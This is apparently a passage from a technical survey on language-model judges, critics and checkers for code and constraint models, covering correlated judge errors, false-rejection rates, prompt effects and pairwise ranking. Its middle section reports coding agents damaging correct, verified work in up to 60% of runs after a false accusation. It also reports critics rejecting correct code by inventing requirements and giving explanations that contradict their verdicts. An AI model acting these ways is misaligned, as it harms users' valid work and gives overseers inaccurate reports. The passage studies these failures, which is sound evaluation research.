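
### Nine models and about two votes

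Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested that remedy with nine models from seven families (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek). The main task was natural language inference, using three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset and used the majority label of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

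| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Expected from independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. The panel's 0.2-point lead on MNLI is only two items and could easily be chance, but its 6.5-point deficit on SNLI is far too large for that. Kohli calculated the last column by simulating the judges' votes independently while keeping each judge's typical mistakes at three levels of difficulty.

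Agreement among all nine judges was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been if they were independent. On MNLI, they gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was wrong for 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges of this quality would be wrong on only about 0.02% of the items on which they all agreed. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items but only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge disagreed.

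Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which the human annotators disagreed most, and 36 of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong came from that third. But ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and fewer than two on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

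Choosing models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly. The average φ was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average φ from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. This result is a reason not to assume that written reasoning makes judges more independent, although a critique before a vote may work differently when there is code to inspect. Rewording the prompt for all nine judges at once left φ almost unchanged, but that doesn't test CP-SynC's approach, which gives different voters different wordings.

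Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. One weighted each judge by its accuracy on items with known answers. Another, the Dawid-Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates solely from the pattern of agreement among the judges.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
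| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted to offset correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the plain majority and what independent judges would achieve. The last method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with those of other judges, closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

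Kohli concludes that no weighting can make up for overlapping errors. That is right if it means that weighting cannot reach the accuracy of independent judges, but weighting can still help. Giving all the weight to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have gained 6.5 points on SNLI. Knowing which judge to favor requires a sample of problems with known answers.

### What a panel should be compared with

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge, favoured its own families' answers less, and cost less than a seventh as much. Kohli says they compared the panel with the average individual judge, but their own summary refers to a single large one. A panel can outperform either and still be less accurate than its best member.

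Kohli's figures fit both findings. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and the panel beat that average by 4.5 points but only matched its best judge. A panel therefore helps when there are no labelled examples and no other way to tell which judge is best. If the judges can be tested on a few hundred labelled cases, using the best one alone may work better.

More recent models show the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had inexpensive 2026 models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, on nine test sets with human grades. They took the median of the three verdicts, which for a yes-or-no criterion is the majority. The median never beat the most accurate judge in the comparison. It equalled that judge on one test set and trailed significantly on three, by as much as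 12.8 points on a set of learners' essays. Rao and Callison-Burch picked the most accurate judge using the same human grades, which gives it a small advantage. With more expensive models or more reasoning effort, the median still wasn't significantly better than the best judge.

The study also included Jev, a different kind of model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on Jev's 84 most confident errors, the three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, where independent errors would have produced about 50%. The human graders disagreed on many of these cases, and they may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. A selection agent faces a similar problem when a user leaves a rule unstated, because every judge reads the same incomplete text and adding another kind of judge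 doesn't supply the missing rule.

Peng and colleagues provide the best evidence that diverse panels could still be worthwhile. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two models' errors was only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on programming records. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with these models' error rates, roughly 13% on the programming records, would overlap by about 7%. An overlap of 20.6% then corresponds to a φ of about 0.24, and three such judges would give about two effective votes. This estimate is rough, but it is well above anything Yang and colleagues' correlations imply for three calls to one model. The evidence also comes from strong models looking for specific faults in long documents, which is closer to reviewing a constraint model than labelling pairs of sentences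 is.

### When more judging lowers precision

Overlapping errors can do more than waste calls. Iyengar worked out when extra judging makes a system's answers worse. In his setting, judges accept or reject each candidate separately, and the system returns one of the accepted candidates at random. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, T the chance that the judging accepts a correct one, and F the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With many candidates, the chance that the returned answer is correct approaches the *precision*, the share of accepted candidates that are correct:

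```
precision = p T / ( p T + (1 − p) F )
```

Only the ratio of F to T matters once p is fixed. Replacing one call with a majority of k calls changes T₁ to Tₖ and F₁ to Fₖ, so precision falls exactly when

```
Fk / F1  >  Tk / T1
```

Extra judge calls lower precision when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. This can happen because a majority vote amplifies whichever way the judges lean on each candidate. Iyengar gives an example in which 60% of the wrong candidates are plausible enough that three calls in four accept them, while only one call in 20 accepts the others. A single call accepts 47% of wrong candidates, and a majority of very many calls accepts 60%, all the plausible ones. If the judges always accept nine tenths of the correct candidates and always reject the rest, T stays at 90% however many calls are made. With p = 0.4, precision then falls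 from 56.1% with one call to about 54% with three and 50.0% with very many.

A rise in false acceptances isn't enough by itself to lower precision. If each call instead accepts every correct candidate with probability 0.6, a majority vote over many calls accepts all of them. Precision then rises from 46.0% to 52.6%, even though the judges accept more wrong candidates than before.

Iyengar checked the condition on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using existing verdicts from eight language-model judges. Each call went to one of the eight at random. The table compares the results of a single call with those of a majority vote of nine calls.

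| | MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Problems on which the precision limit fell | 61% | not stated |
| Problems on which the precision limit rose | not stated | 86% |
| Change in correct answers returned, in points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

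MATH-500 met the condition because many of its wrong answers were convincing: a third of the 11,015 were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Still, the precision limit, averaged over the problems, fell only from 71.8% to 71.7%, so the main drawback was the eight extra calls per candidate. On GPQA the limit rose from 56.9% to 63.8%, and the benefit grew with the number of candidates, from 1.2 points with four to 4.8 with 64.

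These calls went to a mixture of judges. Repeated calls to one model would probably change T and F less in either direction, because a judge that always gives a candidate the same verdict leaves them the same no matter how often the system calls it.

False rejections follow the same rule. On MATH-500, taking the majority of nine judge calls cut the share of correct answers rejected from 6.9% to 4.5%, because most calls accepted most correct answers and the vote overruled the occasional rejection. But voting makes rejection more likely for a correct answer that most calls would reject. If each call has a 40% chance of accepting the answer, a majority of three accepts it 35% of the time, and a majority of nine 27% of the time.

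## How critics come to reject correct work

Many language models lean towards rejection when they review code against a written requirement, and a majority vote amplifies this tendency. Asking them for a critique can make them reject even more often.

### What a critique adds to a verdict

A bare verdict gives no sign of whether the judge found a real fault. A critique makes a claim that someone can check. Sabry Farrag gives an example in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, where Claude Haiku 5.5 reviewed a function that should compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

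```
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)      # a % b: remainder of a divided by b
```

The model rejected the function and explained that gcd(35, 21) calls gcd(14, 21), which calls itself with the same numbers forever. It repaired the function by changing the last line to `gcd(b, a % b)`, which gives the right answer, 7. Six current models correctly rejected buggy programs 3,643 times in this study. According to language-model judges, 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted defect. When the repairs were tested, 93.1% passed.

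Those programs were short and in familiar languages. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models the harder job of reviewing circuit designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. The models cited the real defect in 94% of their 1,309 correct rejections. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of the buggy circuits but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a circuit with a faulty reset, but they blamed valid syntax and never mentioned the reset. A judge that rejects most work will also reject most faulty work, so its correct rejections are weak evidence that it understood the fault.

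An instruction to explain what is wrong and repair it also suggests that something is wrong, and language models often go along with such suggestions. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which coding agents built on 14 recent models had correct, verified work when a message falsely blamed that work for a later failure. The agents could not check the claim, so they should have kept the work and asked for evidence, but they damaged it in up to 60% of runs. A request for a review is much milder than an accusation, but it can have a similar effect.

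### Three prompts for the same programs

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen measured that effect on more than 700 programming tasks from three public collections. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python problems, and QuixBugs contains classic algorithms with known defects. Each task came with one program labelled correct and one labelled buggy. Five models judged the programs without running them, using three prompts. Under the first, the models only had to answer yes or no to whether the code met the requirement. The second also required a short explanation. The third required an explanation and a corrected program only if the verdict was "no".

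The table gives the results on HumanEval. The first figure in each cell is the false-rejection rate and the second is the false-acceptance rate.

| Model | Verdict | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
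| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o accepted four fewer buggy programs but rejected 120 correct ones instead of 43. On MBPP, its false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. Averaged over all five models and three collections, the false rejection rate rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, while the false acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 7.9%.

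The longest prompt produced more false rejections than the bare verdict for every model on every collection, but the middle prompt, which asked for an explanation without a repair, had mixed effects. It lowered Mistral's false rejections on all three collections, but doubled its false acceptances on HumanEval. Gemini's false rejections fell slightly on two collections, and Claude's fell on MBPP. Llama rejected fewer correct programs when asked for a repair as well as an explanation, though still far more than with the bare verdict. On QuixBugs, the repair request also raised Llama's false acceptances from 5% to 30%. Small differences in these figures mean little, because Claude's rate for the longest prompt on HumanEval is 46.0% in another table of the same paper, ten points higher than here.

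All three prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, so unless a model reasons privately first, writing the explanation can't have caused it to reject an answer. The request itself must have changed the verdict. One possible reason is that the longest prompt has two further steps that apply only after a "no", so a model that answers "yes" leaves most of the task undone. Farrag suggests that models tend to agree with the premise of a request. Neither study tested these possible reasons directly.

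### What the mistaken critiques claimed

Jin and Chen took 4,190 explanations for rejecting programs labelled correct and sorted them by the main fault alleged. Four kinds of fault accounted for 87.2% of the explanations. The last column gives an invented example of each kind, based on the N-Queens model shown earlier.

| Alleged fault | Share | What a mistaken critic might say about N-Queens |
|---|---|---|
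| Logic error | 48.2% | Nothing stops two queens from sharing a row. (The array allows only one queen per row.) |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The model must list every solution. (The statement asks for one.) |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | Columns should run from 1 to n − 1. (The board has n columns.) |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The diagonal rule should apply only to neighboring squares. (Queens attack at any distance.) |

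The critics mostly alleged that the code would do the wrong thing, and rarely complained about speed, style or numerical precision. The most common allegation from all five models was a logic error, and the critics often gave no input on which the code would fail.

Mahmud found similar mistakes in the circuit reviews. Some models misapplied Verilog's rules, such as those on how many bits a calculation keeps. Others invented requirements about timing or reset style, or objected to legal constructs from a newer version of the language.

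Adding critics doesn't always expose an invented fault. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some of them were assigned to argue against each finding. A single test showed that the flaw did not exist.

Critics sometimes give explanations that contradict their verdicts. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare each verdict with its explanation, without judging the code. It found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, and 93% of them were rejections whose explanations described the code as correct. Gemini's answers had 147, and in 88% of those the model accepted a program but described a defect in it. Mistral's had 158, mostly of this second kind. If the check covered every answer with an explanation, about 2% of GPT-4o's answers and 5% of Gemini's and Mistral's were contradictory.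 When the models were also asked to repair the code, contradictory or unclear explanations became more common for GPT-4o and less common for Gemini.

### When the critic was right

Some of the programs labelled correct were wrong. In one MBPP task, the program must find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program labelled correct returns 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. A model that rejects this program is right, but the benchmark counts the rejection as false.

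Farrag repeated the experiment with six models available in November 2026, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked the labels. The released MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them. The 533 MBPP pairs also contained only 91 distinct programs labelled correct, so one mislabelled program could count against a model several times. The repetition also affects Jin and Chen's fault classes, because their error rates imply that about three quarters of the 4,190 rejections came from MBPP.

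After a first audit with stronger tests, the six models rejected 10.6% of the programs labeled correct when asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when asked for an explanation and a repair. Farrag then examined these rejected programs and found dozens more real defects. Correcting the labels again lowered the false rejection rate to 3.7% for the verdict alone and 5.9% for the longest prompt. The models accepted about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt. The corrected rates may be slightly low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

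Better labels don't explain all of the improvement since Jin and Chen's study. Under their original scoring, the newer models rejected 14.9% and 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, about a third of the earlier rates. The longest prompt still multiplied false rejections by about 1.4, as it had for the older models. Larger models did better in the two families where Farrag compared sizes. With the longest prompt and the first set of audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Even a coding agent that could execute programs, running GPT-6.2 Astra, rejected 26 of the 143 HumanEval programs that those labels marked correct.

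Even a low rate of rejecting correct programs matters when most candidates are correct. If ten of 100 programs were buggy, a critic given the longest prompt would reject about 15 at the corrected rates, and about five of those would be correct.

Mahmud's circuit reviews show that critics can over-reject even when the labels are reliable. The benchmark has 114 pairs of correct and buggy circuits that share a specification. Mahmud confirmed the labels by simulation and set aside six pairs in which the "buggy" circuit failed only because of a quirk of the simulator. Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy circuits, but false-rejection rates ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught every bug and rejected 13.2% of the correct circuits, while GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9%. Together, the models made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances.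 MiniZinc, like Verilog, is much rarer than Python, so these rates may be a better guide than Farrag's to reviews of constraint models.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A critique can also make a judge more accurate if it comes before the verdict. Mahmud separately varied whether the reason came before or after the verdict and whether the prompt told the model to trace the circuit step by step. The table shows the three models that benefited most, again with false rejections listed before false acceptances.

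| Order of the answer | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then short reason | 58.8% / 1.8% | 53.5% / 2.6% | 38.6% / 3.5% |
| Verdict, then step-by-step trace | 61.4% / 3.5% | 58.8% / 3.5% | 34.2% / 1.8% |
| Short reason, then verdict | 33.3% / 10.5% | 23.7% / 13.2% | 27.2% / 2.6% |
| Step-by-step trace, then verdict | 19.3% / 8.8% | 18.4% / 14.0% | 15.8% / 3.5% |

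Tracing the circuit after the verdict hardly helped, because the model had already committed to an answer. In 15 answers, a model's reasoning contradicted the verdict it had just given. Gemma, for example, accepted a circuit and then explained that it computed the wrong logical operation. Putting the reasoning before the verdict resolved all 15 contradictions. The two GPT models improved partly because they became more lenient, as they also accepted more buggy circuits. Gemma's false acceptance rate stayed at 3.5%, so it became better at distinguishing correct circuits from buggy ones. Models that already reasoned at length changed little.

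Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tried a more structured, two-phase prompt. The model first lists everything the program must do to meet the requirement, including edge cases. It then checks the code against each item and gives its verdict last. A fixed list should make it harder for the model to add a requirement halfway through the review, although it can still put an invented one on the list.

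The two-phase prompt lowered the false rejection rate in seven of nine combinations of model and collection, compared with asking only for a verdict. GPT-4o's rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 28.0%. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet on QuixBugs, where the rate rose from 20.0% to 22.5%, and GPT-4o on MBPP, where it rose from 36.3% to 51.7%. A second prompt had the model describe the required behavior and the code's actual behavior before comparing them. This reduced GPT-4o's rate on HumanEval to 14.6%.

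These tests used only programs labelled correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have had a perfect score. The tests can't show whether the prompts improved judgment or just made the models more lenient. The baseline is also unstable, since GPT-4o's false-rejection rate for a bare verdict on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 26.2% in the later study.

### Judging candidates against each other

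A critic that finds fault with everything is useless as an accept-or-reject test, but it may still rank candidates correctly. Suppose it rates the seriousness of each candidate's faults from 0 to 10, giving a correct candidate 3 and a wrong one 7. A system that accepts only ratings below 2 rejects both, while a system that picks the lowest rating returns the correct one. Imagining the same amount of extra fault in every candidate can make the critic reject correct ones, but it doesn't change how the critic ranks them.

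In Mahmud's results, GPT-4.1 rejected both circuits in 66 of the 114 pairs when it judged the circuits one at a time. In 47 pairs it accepted one circuit and rejected the other, and in 46 of those it accepted the correct one. It almost never favored the wrong circuit, but it usually gave both the same verdict.

Mahmud also showed the model each pair side by side, once in each order, and asked which circuit met the specification. The model could answer "tie" or "neither", although one circuit in each pair was correct.

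| Model | False rejections, one at a time | Correct choices out of 228 | "Neither" | Correct when it did not answer "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 166 | 40 | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 148 | 16 | 70% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 189 | 34 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 179 | 43 | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 225 | 3 | 100% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemma rejected many correct circuits when they judged them alone. When they compared circuits side by side, most of their errors were "neither" answers, and they nearly always chose correctly when they picked one. Llama also rejected many correct circuits but ranked poorly, so a high false-rejection rate isn't enough to tell whether a model can rank. Comparison doesn't always help, since gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, did somewhat worse with the circuits side by side. An ordinary reviewer has no correct version to compare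 with, as Mahmud points out, but a system choosing among several candidates often does.

Comparison can also help when judges are too lenient. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, found that GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight older models they tested, accepted half of the wrong programs. *V1* (2026) reports that models scoring solutions in isolation often give high scores to plausible wrong ones. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports 86% accuracy on 500 pairs when the two solutions were judged together and 59% when they were judged one at a time, and attributes the difference to leniency in the separate judgments. Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict varies with the model, the task and the prompt, but comparing two candidates cancels the part of the bias that affects both equally.

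Zhou and colleagues turn many such comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate i a strength sᵢ and sets

```
P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(si − sj)))
```

The strengths are chosen to best fit the observed results. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 20 programs for each of 192 programming problems. The top-ranked program was correct on 72% of the problems, compared with 61% for a program picked at random. At least one of the 20 programs was correct on 83% of the problems.

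The formula depends only on differences in strength, so adding the same number to every strength doesn't change the result. The ranking therefore can't show whether any candidate is good enough. If all 20 programs are wrong, one of them still comes first. With a prompt in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), the model compares all the solutions and then rates each from 1 (incorrect) to 10 (correct and robust). The highest rating can determine the winner and indicate whether any candidate is acceptable.

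### What follows for a vote of "none"

Song and Cohen's selection agents see all the candidates together and write their reasons before voting, which should help them choose. A vote for "none" still requires an absolute judgment, and GPT-5.4's 43 "neither" answers show how often that judgment can be wrong even when a model ranks well. Voting probably won't correct these errors if all the agents use the same model. When Mahmud took the majority of five GPT-5.4 verdicts on each circuit, the false rejection rate was 29.8%, compared with 28.9% for a single verdict.

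Whether the option is worth having depends on what happens after a vote for "none". Let c be the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. On those problems, the agents wrongly vote for none with probability q. If they had to choose a candidate instead, they would be right with probability a, and a restart would succeed with probability s₁. On the other problems, they rightly vote for none with probability d, and a restart succeeds with probability s₀. Allowing the vote then changes overall accuracy by

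```
(1 − c) d s0  −  c q (a − s1)
```

Suppose c = 0.8, d = 0.5, s₀ = 0.2, q = 0.1, a = 0.9 and s₁ = 0.8. The "none" option then gains 2.0 percentage points on problems that had no correct candidate and loses 0.8 on the rest. The loss from false "none" verdicts is small here because a restart usually solves those problems.

In CP-SynC's last round, a vote for none leads to a random choice instead of a restart. That vote gains nothing if every candidate is wrong, and if one of three is correct, a false "none" cuts the chance of returning it from 90% to 33% in this example, a loss of 4.5 points overall. A better design would have the agents rank the candidates in every round and separately mark whether the best one is acceptable. The system could then restart while it has restarts left, and in the last round return the top-ranked candidate with a warning.

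Agents should also have to give evidence when they vote for none of the candidates. Jin and Chen suggest requiring a critic to cite the exact clause that the code violates and give an input on which the code fails. For a constraint model, the equivalent would be an arrangement that the model allows but the problem statement forbids, or one that the model wrongly excludes. An agent that can't produce either kind of arrangement for the best candidate only suspects an error, which may be a reason to rank that candidate lower but isn't enough to reject the whole set.

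## How checkers miss wrong answers and reject correct ones

A checker's error message can identify which rule an output breaks and where, which is more detail than many critiques include. But the checker tests only whether the output satisfies its code, and the language model that wrote that code may have misread the problem.

### From a problem statement to assertions

A checker consists mainly of *assertions*, conditions that must be true of the output. Song and Cohen's validation agents first list the constraints in the problem statement, then turn each one into an assertion about the input data and the proposed solution. The output format determines what the code looks like. In the N-Queens example in their prompt, the answer is a list with one entry per column, giving the row of the queen in that column. Two queens can't share a column in this format, so the checker needs only two assertions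 for each pair of columns i < j:

```
queens[i] != queens[j]                  # different rows
abs(queens[i] - queens[j]) != j - i     # different diagonals
```

The model can leave out a rule, add one, or misread what a number in the output means. The format description in that prompt gives the length of the list but not whether row numbers start at 0 or 1. Python counts list positions from 0, while the MiniZinc example in the modeling agents' prompt numbers positions on the board from 1, so either reading is plausible.

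Suppose the board is 4 × 4, with rows numbered 1 to 4, and three checkers test three answers. All three checkers check that the row numbers are on the board, but one lacks the diagonal rule and another numbers the rows 0 to 3.

| Answer | Correct checker | Checker without the diagonal rule | Checker for rows 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4, 1, 3], correct | accepts | accepts | **rejects** |
| [1, 2, 3, 4], all on one diagonal | rejects | **accepts** | rejects |
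| [1, 3, 0, 2], misnumbered | rejects | rejects | **accepts** |

The missing rule causes a false acceptance. The wrong numbering causes both kinds of error, because the checker rejects the correct answer and accepts the same arrangement with 1 subtracted from every row. It also correctly rejects [1, 2, 3, 4], but its error message may mention only that row 4 is off the board. An agent that relied on this message would renumber the rows and leave the queens on the diagonal.

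If two of the three checkers number the rows 0 to 3, the majority vote also rejects [2, 4, 1, 3] and accepts [1, 3, 0, 2].

A checker can also avoid false rejections by testing less. The short N-Queens checker in the section on CP-SynC compares pairs of queens but never checks that they are on the board, so it accepts both numberings but would also accept [2, 4, 1, 30]. A clearer output format is a better solution. Song and Cohen describe a grid of zeros and ones for N-Queens, mainly because the list format reveals part of the constraint model. A grid also has no row numbers to misread, although the checker must then test the columns too.

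### What one output cannot show

Even a checker with every rule right examines only the solution the solver returned. If the problem asks for the best solution, the checker can confirm that this one is allowed but not that it is the best. Suppose the task is to color a map with as few colors as possible so that neighboring regions differ. A checker can confirm that an answer is valid and uses four colors, but it would have to search for a valid three-color answer to find out whether four were necessary.

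The candidate's own solver may not help, because a proof of optimality applies only to the constraint model the solver was given. If that model contains a rule the user never asked for, the solver may prove that four colors are the minimum under that rule, even if fewer would solve the user's problem. A checker can catch a forbidden solution caused by a missing constraint, but an extra constraint is harder to catch because the solution is still allowed, though it may be worse than necessary. CP-SynC's solver check also accepts solutions that the solver hasn't proved optimal, so an answer can pass all four checks even if the solver ran out of time to improve it.

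A constraint model can also work on one input and fail on another. For example, an N-Queens model might forbid shared diagonals only for queens in neighboring columns. On a 4 × 4 board it has the same two solutions as the correct model, so even a checker that examined every solution would find nothing wrong. On a 5 × 5 board it allows 14 arrangements, but only ten are correct. In the incorrect arrangement [3, 1, 5, 2, 4], the queens in the first and third columns share a diagonal.

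*OptArgus* (2026) describes similar errors in optimization models. A model may weaken "exactly two" to "at most two", or omit a cost that happens to be zero in the test data, and still reach the correct optimal value. *ORGEval* (2025) argues that a model should count as correct only if it works for all possible data. Ordinary programs can have the same problem. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes generated code that set an environment variable by replacing every line that began with the variable's name. Setting `key` could then overwrite `keys`, but a test on a machine without `keys` would not reveal the error.

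Testing on more inputs would catch some of these errors. Michailidis and colleagues point out that a conventional test of a constraint model requires knowing the correct model or solution in advance. A checker that tests whether a solution follows the rules needs neither, so a system could reuse it on boards of several sizes. The optimal value would still be unknown, and some of the new inputs might have no solution.

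### When a correct candidate fails to produce a solution

CP-SynC's solver check can reject a correct candidate, even though the test seems objective. It rejects a candidate outright if the solver reports that no solution exists, can't determine whether one exists, or reaches the 30-second limit.

Correct optimization models can be slow to solve. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from 11 language models with expert solutions to 561 optimization tasks. For every language model, most of the correct programs took longer to solve than the expert versions. In two examples, GPT-5.5 wrote correct models that took about 178 and 236 times as long to solve as the expert's. The first assigned departments to cities and used a yes-or-no variable for every interaction between two departments, where the expert's version used continuous variables. If the expert's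 version took 0.2 seconds, GPT-5.5's would take about 36 seconds and fail CP-SynC's check.

Li and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so most differences are presumably smaller. They also used a different solver and a different kind of optimization. Still, a slow model can be hard to recognize from its size. Of the correct programs with fewer variables and linear constraints than the expert version, 57% took longer to solve.

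*Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026) uses a second test to separate slow models from those without a solution. If the solver finds nothing in 60 seconds, the evaluation removes the objective and allows 600 seconds to find any solution. Timing also affects the results, since about 3% of the verdicts on whether a revised model did better or worse than the original changed between repeated runs.

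CP-SynC has no such second test. Song and Cohen say the check returns the solver's status, but the only repair prompt they give for this stage describes the result as unsatisfiable, meaning no solution exists. If a modeling agent receives that message after a timeout, it may look for a contradiction in a candidate that is correct but slow.

A correct model fails the solver check when the problem has no solution. For example, three queens can't be placed on a 3 × 3 board without attacking each other, but a model that omits the diagonal rule returns [1, 2, 3] and passes. The hard gate then removes every correct candidate and keeps a wrong one before any checker or selection agent reviews them.

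CP-SynC treats a finding that no solution exists as an error to repair, even when the finding is correct. This can't happen in Song and Cohen's benchmark, where every problem has a solution, but it can in practice. For example, a school with too few rooms for its exams needs to learn that no timetable is possible.

### False rejections in CP-SynC

Song and Cohen measured how often their language models rejected material known to be correct. For each of the 100 problems, each language model wrote three checkers to test the reference model's solution and three critiques of the reference model itself, all at temperature 0.

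| Language model | Checkers rejecting the reference solution | Critiques rejecting the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Next | 25.3% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.0% | 72.0% |

For every language model, the critiques rejected correct work more often than the checkers did, but the two columns cover different tasks. A checker tests a few numbers in a fixed format, while a critic reads a whole constraint model, which may state the rules in an unfamiliar way. The critic also had no other candidate to compare it with, and many of the language models in Mahmud's circuit reviews were too strict under that condition.

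Song and Cohen did not measure false acceptance. A checker with no assertions would have a false-rejection rate of zero, so Claude's rate of 14.7% could mean that its checkers were more accurate or that they tested less. The figures do show that a single checker's rejection is weak grounds for discarding a candidate.

They also don't show how often a majority of three checkers would be wrong. If the checkers' errors were independent, a majority would reject about 17% of the correct solutions for Gemini, instead of 26.0%. If all three misread the same problems, the rate would stay at 26.0%.

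### Programs screened by their own tests

*From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, for ordinary Python programs. In October 2026, two language models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and gpt-oss-120b, each made four attempts at every task in two groups of 32 from HumanEval. The models had to write at least three tests for each program. A screen accepted a program only if it passed its own tests and those tests included at least three distinct assertions about the requested function.

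Usami and colleagues then ran all 504 usable programs on a much larger independent test suite. The table counts a program as correct if it passed that suite.

| Model and task group | Correct programs | Correct but rejected | Wrong programs | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, first | 119 | 43 | 4 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 113 | 20 | 15 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, second | 113 | 34 | 13 | 4 |
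| gpt-oss-120b, second | 112 | 14 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 457 | 111 | 47 | 24 |

The screen rejected 24% of the correct programs and accepted 51% of the wrong ones, so the share of correct programs rose only from 90.7% to 93.5%. Some of the programs marked wrong are debatable. All four wrong programs from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in the first group were for the same task, where one program, unlike the official solution, counted 1.0 as an integer.

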